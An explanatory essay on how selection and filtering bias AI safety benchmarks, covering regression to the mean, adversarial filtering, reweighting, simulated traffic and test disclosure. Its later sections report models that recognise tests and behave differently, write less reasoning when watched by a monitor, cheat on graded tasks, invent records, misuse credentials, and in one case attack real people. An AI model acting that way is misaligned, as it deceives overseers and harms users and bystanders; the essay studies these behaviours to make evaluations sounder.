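An evaluator can correct a raw failure rate of 10.9% to the true 3.9% by weighting the results, because they know how strongly the selection favoured risky prompts. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the selection probabilities are unknown, or if some of the possible tests had no chance of being selected. Running more tests chosen in the same way won't help either.

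### Keeping the tests that one model failed

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each have a 10% chance of failing any prompt, independently of each other. An evaluator runs A on 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 it fails as a benchmark. A's recorded failure rate on this benchmark is 100%, while B fails only about 10 of the prompts, so B looks far better. But if the evaluator runs A on the same prompts again, A also fails only about 10.

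If an evaluator picks out the prompts with bad results and runs them again, the results will tend to improve even if the system hasn't changed. The first results were partly bad luck, and the luck on the second run is independent of the first. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Regression to the mean can also look like progress. Suppose a developer collects the tests its current model failed, trains a new model, and finds that it fails only 10% of them. If the two models are like A and B, the new one is no better. The developer should rerun the old model on the same tests and compare the two results.

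Real models also have stable weaknesses. Suppose A always fails on 50 of the 1,000 prompts and has a 5.3% chance of failing each of the others, so its overall failure rate is again 10%. The 100 prompts it fails will be the 50 it always fails and about 50 it failed by chance. The next table shows the failure rates on those 100 prompts, depending on whether B has the same weaknesses.

| Cause of A's failures | A, recorded run | A, rerun | B |
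|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Half chance, half weaknesses unrelated to B's | 100% | 53% | 10% |
| Half chance, half weaknesses that B shares | 100% | 53% | 53% |

A rerun removes the effect of chance, but the tests still over-represent A's stable weaknesses. In the second row, A still looks five times as bad as B, although both fail on 10% of the full pool. In the third row, the comparison between the models is fair, but both failure rates are about five times too high.

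Weights can't correct this, because the benchmark contains none of the 900 prompts that A passed and so provides no information about how B does on them. A single run also doesn't show how likely each prompt was to enter the benchmark, since that depends on A's chance of failing it.

### What filtering did to rankings

Adversarial filtering makes a benchmark harder by removing the items that are easy for a chosen model, the filter model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects rankings, using 18 language models and four sets of questions about English text. The researchers used each model in turn as the filter, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions.

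An algorithm called AFLite chose which questions to remove. A filter model first converts each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a separate training set, removes the evaluation questions that enough classifiers get right, and repeats. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the questions.

On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which filter the researchers used. Noise may be one reason, because with strong filters all the scores on MNLI and a similar dataset fell between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places.

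Almost every model dropped several places, and none rose, when the filter came from the same pretrained model as the model being ranked. The researchers had trained the ranked versions separately from the filter versions, so noise from one unlucky run doesn't explain the drop. It resembles the case in the second row of the table, where the chosen tests over-represent a model's own weaknesses and a rerun doesn't help.

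Asking people to write questions that defeat a particular model seems to have a similar effect. For the last two rounds of a dataset called ANLI, writers aimed their questions at RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored about as well as guessing would on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly worse, so its score can't be a fair measure of its ability. Phang and colleagues had only two such datasets and two of the models targeted this way, so they drew no firm conclusion about this method.

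Filtering also favoured questions whose answers people disagreed about. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Some of these questions may have been hard or ambiguous, and others mislabelled. Even a few wrong labels matter after filtering. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled, and a model gives the correct answer 95% of the time. It will appear to fail about 19 of the mislabelled questions and will really fail about 49 of the other 980, so mislabelled questions will make up about 28% of its apparent failures. Rerunning the model won't remove these false failures, because it will keep giving the correct answer and the grader will keep marking it wrong.

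The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and there is little direct evidence from current models. The best recent check comes from *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, whose filter worked in the opposite direction. It kept harmful questions only if models from at least two of five families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) refused them, which could make those families look safer than they are. *JMedEthicBench* compared models from these families with three models from outside them. The two groups had similar safety scores on most of the 2,345 questions, and the differences went both ways. This suggests that the bias was small, but the comparison included only three outside models, and a real difference in safety between the groups could have hidden the bias.

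*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) uses a similar filter, keeping only physics problems that GPT-5 solved, in one attempt for easier problems and in at least one of three for hard ones. According to the paper, the collection is likely to favour GPT-5's family, which would affect its validity as a benchmark, but it was built for training.

### Making failure-based tests fairer

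Tests based on failures are still useful because they stay difficult after models have begun to pass nearly everything else, and they show engineers what to fix. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company finds a new way for a model to fail, it often creates a fixed set of tasks around that failure and runs later models on them to see whether the problem has returned. It also uses AI agents that adapt tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour. With these agents, it has caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

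Using several filter models stops one model's weaknesses from dominating the selection, but the recorded failure rates depend on how the models' results are combined. Suppose three models each have an independent 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. If the evaluator keeps every prompt that at least one model fails, about 271 remain, and each filter model's recorded failure rate is about 37%. Requiring at least two failures leaves about 28 prompts and a recorded rate of about 68%. If all three models have to fail, only about one prompt would remain by chance, so a much larger set would consist mostly of prompts that expose weaknesses the models share.

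Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, tried the most permissive rule on a test of social bias. They generated variations of existing test sentences and kept those that at least one of three models got wrong. The new test was also hard for a fourth model, ALBERT, which they had kept out of the filtering. ALBERT's score fell from well above 90% on the original test to 68.9% on the new one. Two of the filter models scored at least 60.2%, but the third, ELECTRA, scored only 33.8%. When one failure is enough to keep an item, most of the items kept are ones that the weakest model got wrong. That model was probably ELECTRA, since it had also done worst on the original test.

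An evaluator can also filter with models that won't appear in the final comparison. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) does this with slightly smaller models than the ones it evaluates. But Phang and colleagues' results suggest that filtering with a model can also put closely related models at a disadvantage, so it's best to filter with models from several developers.

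Whatever the filter, the evaluator should discard the run used to select the tests and report only new runs. They should also test every model on a uniform random sample of the original pool. In the second row of the table, A and B fail 53% and 10% of the selected prompts, but on 200 random prompts both would fail about 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

### A pool that differs from real use

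A test set can also mislead when nobody has filtered it against a model. Language models often write test prompts, and their prompts can cluster on a few themes and leave out typing errors, less common languages and long conversations. Which model writes the prompts can also affect how the tested models compare. According to *OenoBench* (2026), a wine question set, questions written by Google's models were harder for every model family, while those written by Anthropic's models were easier only for Anthropic's models.

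As with strata, the evaluator can weight each kind of request by its share of real use. Suppose they run 400 prompts from a machine-written pool:

| Kind of request | Share of pool | Share of real use | Tests | Failures | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and hacking | 60% | 2% | 240 | 48 | 0.4 points |
| Health and law | 30% | 18% | 120 | 6 | 0.9 points |
| Everyday questions | 10% | 65% | 40 | 1 | 1.6 points |
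| Conversations of over 50 messages | 0% | 15% | 0 | none observed | unknown |

The raw failure rate is 55/400, or 13.8%. After weighting, the three tested groups contribute 2.9 percentage points in total, more than half of which comes from one failure among the everyday questions. The total would have been 1.3 points with no failures there and 4.6 with two. Weighting has removed the bias towards fraud and hacking, but the result now depends heavily on the 40 everyday questions, which represent most real use. Running more of them would fix this.

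Reweighting cannot correct for the missing long conversations, because nobody ran those tests. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.9%, if the model never fails in long conversations, to 17.9%, if it always does. Dividing 2.9% by 0.85 gives a single estimate of 3.4%, but this assumes that the model fails as often in long conversations as in the rest of its use. The data provide no evidence for that assumption, and long conversations may well be riskier.

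Real use also changes. If questions about health and law grow from 18% to 36% of use, replacing everyday questions, the contribution of the tested groups rises from 2.9 to 3.4 points. An evaluator who has published results for each group can recalculate this without running more tests. But a new kind of use, such as giving the model access to a company's payment system, needs new tests.

Developers can overlook a dangerous situation even with a large set of tests. In its analysis of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour as severe as what occurred. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise set up wrongly, so it cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Running the existing tests more often would not have revealed how a model handles such a task.

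### Tests drawn from real traffic

The most direct way to match real use is to take prompts from it. OpenAI, for example, simulates ChatGPT traffic by having a new model answer messages from recent conversations. The company has extended the method to agents, which also need tools. A second language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original files and a record of the original session, so the tested agent can take steps that the agent in that session didn't.

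OpenAI used such a simulation to compare two models on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misbehaviour flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Few benchmarks provide evidence about realistic work on this scale. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor, because it sometimes wrote down less of its reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's failures but only 40% of Astra's, equal failure rates would produce the same twofold difference in flags. People would have to check a random sample of unflagged sessions to rule this out.

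Records of real use also have gaps. OpenAI notes that its internal records reflect how its researchers work and may not represent other users. Records also can't include requests for features that don't exist yet. Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use, and outside evaluators usually have no access to them.

Testers can instead study how people use a system and write new prompts in the same style. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It draws on how real users ask this question and covers five languages, in text and speech. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts.

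### Tests that the model recognises

Even a test that exactly copies a real request is useful only if the model responds as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's findings from testing leading models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

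A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tries to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal activity as well as their words. It found signs that awareness of a test had affected a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how those choices changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell whether the published failure rates are too low or too high.

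Failure rates measured in tests could be too high. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57–84% of test runs, but in only 5–24% of the real cases.

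A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. An experiment supports this explanation: telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

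A small experiment on another model had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Together, the two studies suggest that no single correction factor would work for every model and test.

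Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of the tests. The measured failure rate will on average be

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.16%

The standard error is 0.76 percentage points with 200 tests and 0.08 with 20,000. With 20,000 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0% to 1.3%. The extra tests make the evaluator much more confident in an estimate that is less than a quarter of the failure rate in real use.

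Counting only the transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test leaves about eight of the 200 in this example, and those eight may be unusual. For instance, they may have looked less like a test because they offered less opportunity to misbehave. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article). For example, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

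A better use of the budget is to vary the signs that might reveal a test, such as invented data or a convenient obstacle, and see whether behaviour changes. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The developer has to repeat this work for each new model, because a new model may easily recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous one. Models can recognise even replayed conversations as tests if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. A recognisable test can still help to rank models. In OpenAI's study, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

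Evaluators also shouldn't dismiss a failure because the model thought the situation was a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem.

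### Using the same tests again

Developers will want to use the selected tests to improve their models, but results on those tests can then overstate the improvement. Suppose a model fails 10% of the prompts in a pool, including 10 of the 100 selected as tests, and engineers train it on those 100 until it fails only 2. Its failure rate on the rest of the pool may have fallen only to 8%. That is a reduction of about 20%, compared with 80% on the tests.

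The same thing can happen without any training on the tests. Suppose an engineer has 20 versions of a model, each with a 10% failure rate, and picks the one that does best on 100 prompts. If the versions fail independently, the winner will fail about five prompts on average. On new prompts, its failure rate will return to about 10%. This is regression to the mean again, caused by choosing between models instead of between prompts.

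Published tests can also enter a model's training data by accident. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that models may repeat memorised safe answers to public tests of social bias and so appear fairer than they are. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that what a model learns from tests can also affect its behaviour only on tests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it also misbehaved on tasks it had otherwise refused. The experiment was about bad behaviour, but good behaviour learned from tests might be limited in the same way.

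The usual safeguard is to divide the tests at random before anyone starts working with them. Engineers can use one part freely, while the other stays sealed until the model is finished. If the final model fails 2% of the first part and 8% of the second, the 8% is the figure to report. The sealed part has to be large enough to show such a difference. With 100 prompts in each part, a gap of six points is only about two standard errors. The sealed part also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions, so a long project needs a supply of new tests.

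### What to disclose

Readers can't see most of these problems from a published failure rate alone. The next table lists what an evaluator should publish with the rate, using a test of the office agent as an example.

| What to disclose | Example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pool | 12,000 staff requests from October 2026, in English, none longer than 20 messages | See which uses the result doesn't cover |
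| Selection rule and probabilities | All 800 payment requests and a random 400 of the other 11,200, so the chances were 100% and 3.6% | Calculate an unbiased failure rate or weight the results for a different use |
| Models used in selection | An older version of the agent sorted the requests into the two groups | Check whether the selection could favour or harm a related model |
| Stopping rule | 1,200 tests, fixed in advance | Judge whether the confidence interval is valid |
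| Reruns | Three new answers per request, none from a run used to select tests | Separate stable failures from chance |
| Earlier use of the tests | None in training or in choosing between versions | Judge whether the result is likely to hold for new requests |
| Recognition of tests | The agent mentioned a test in 30% of transcripts | Judge how far behaviour in real use might differ |

If the evaluator added tests because an earlier model had failed them, their results belong on a separate line, because those tests have no selection probabilities. The evaluator can publish all of this and withhold the prompts to keep them out of the next model's training data.
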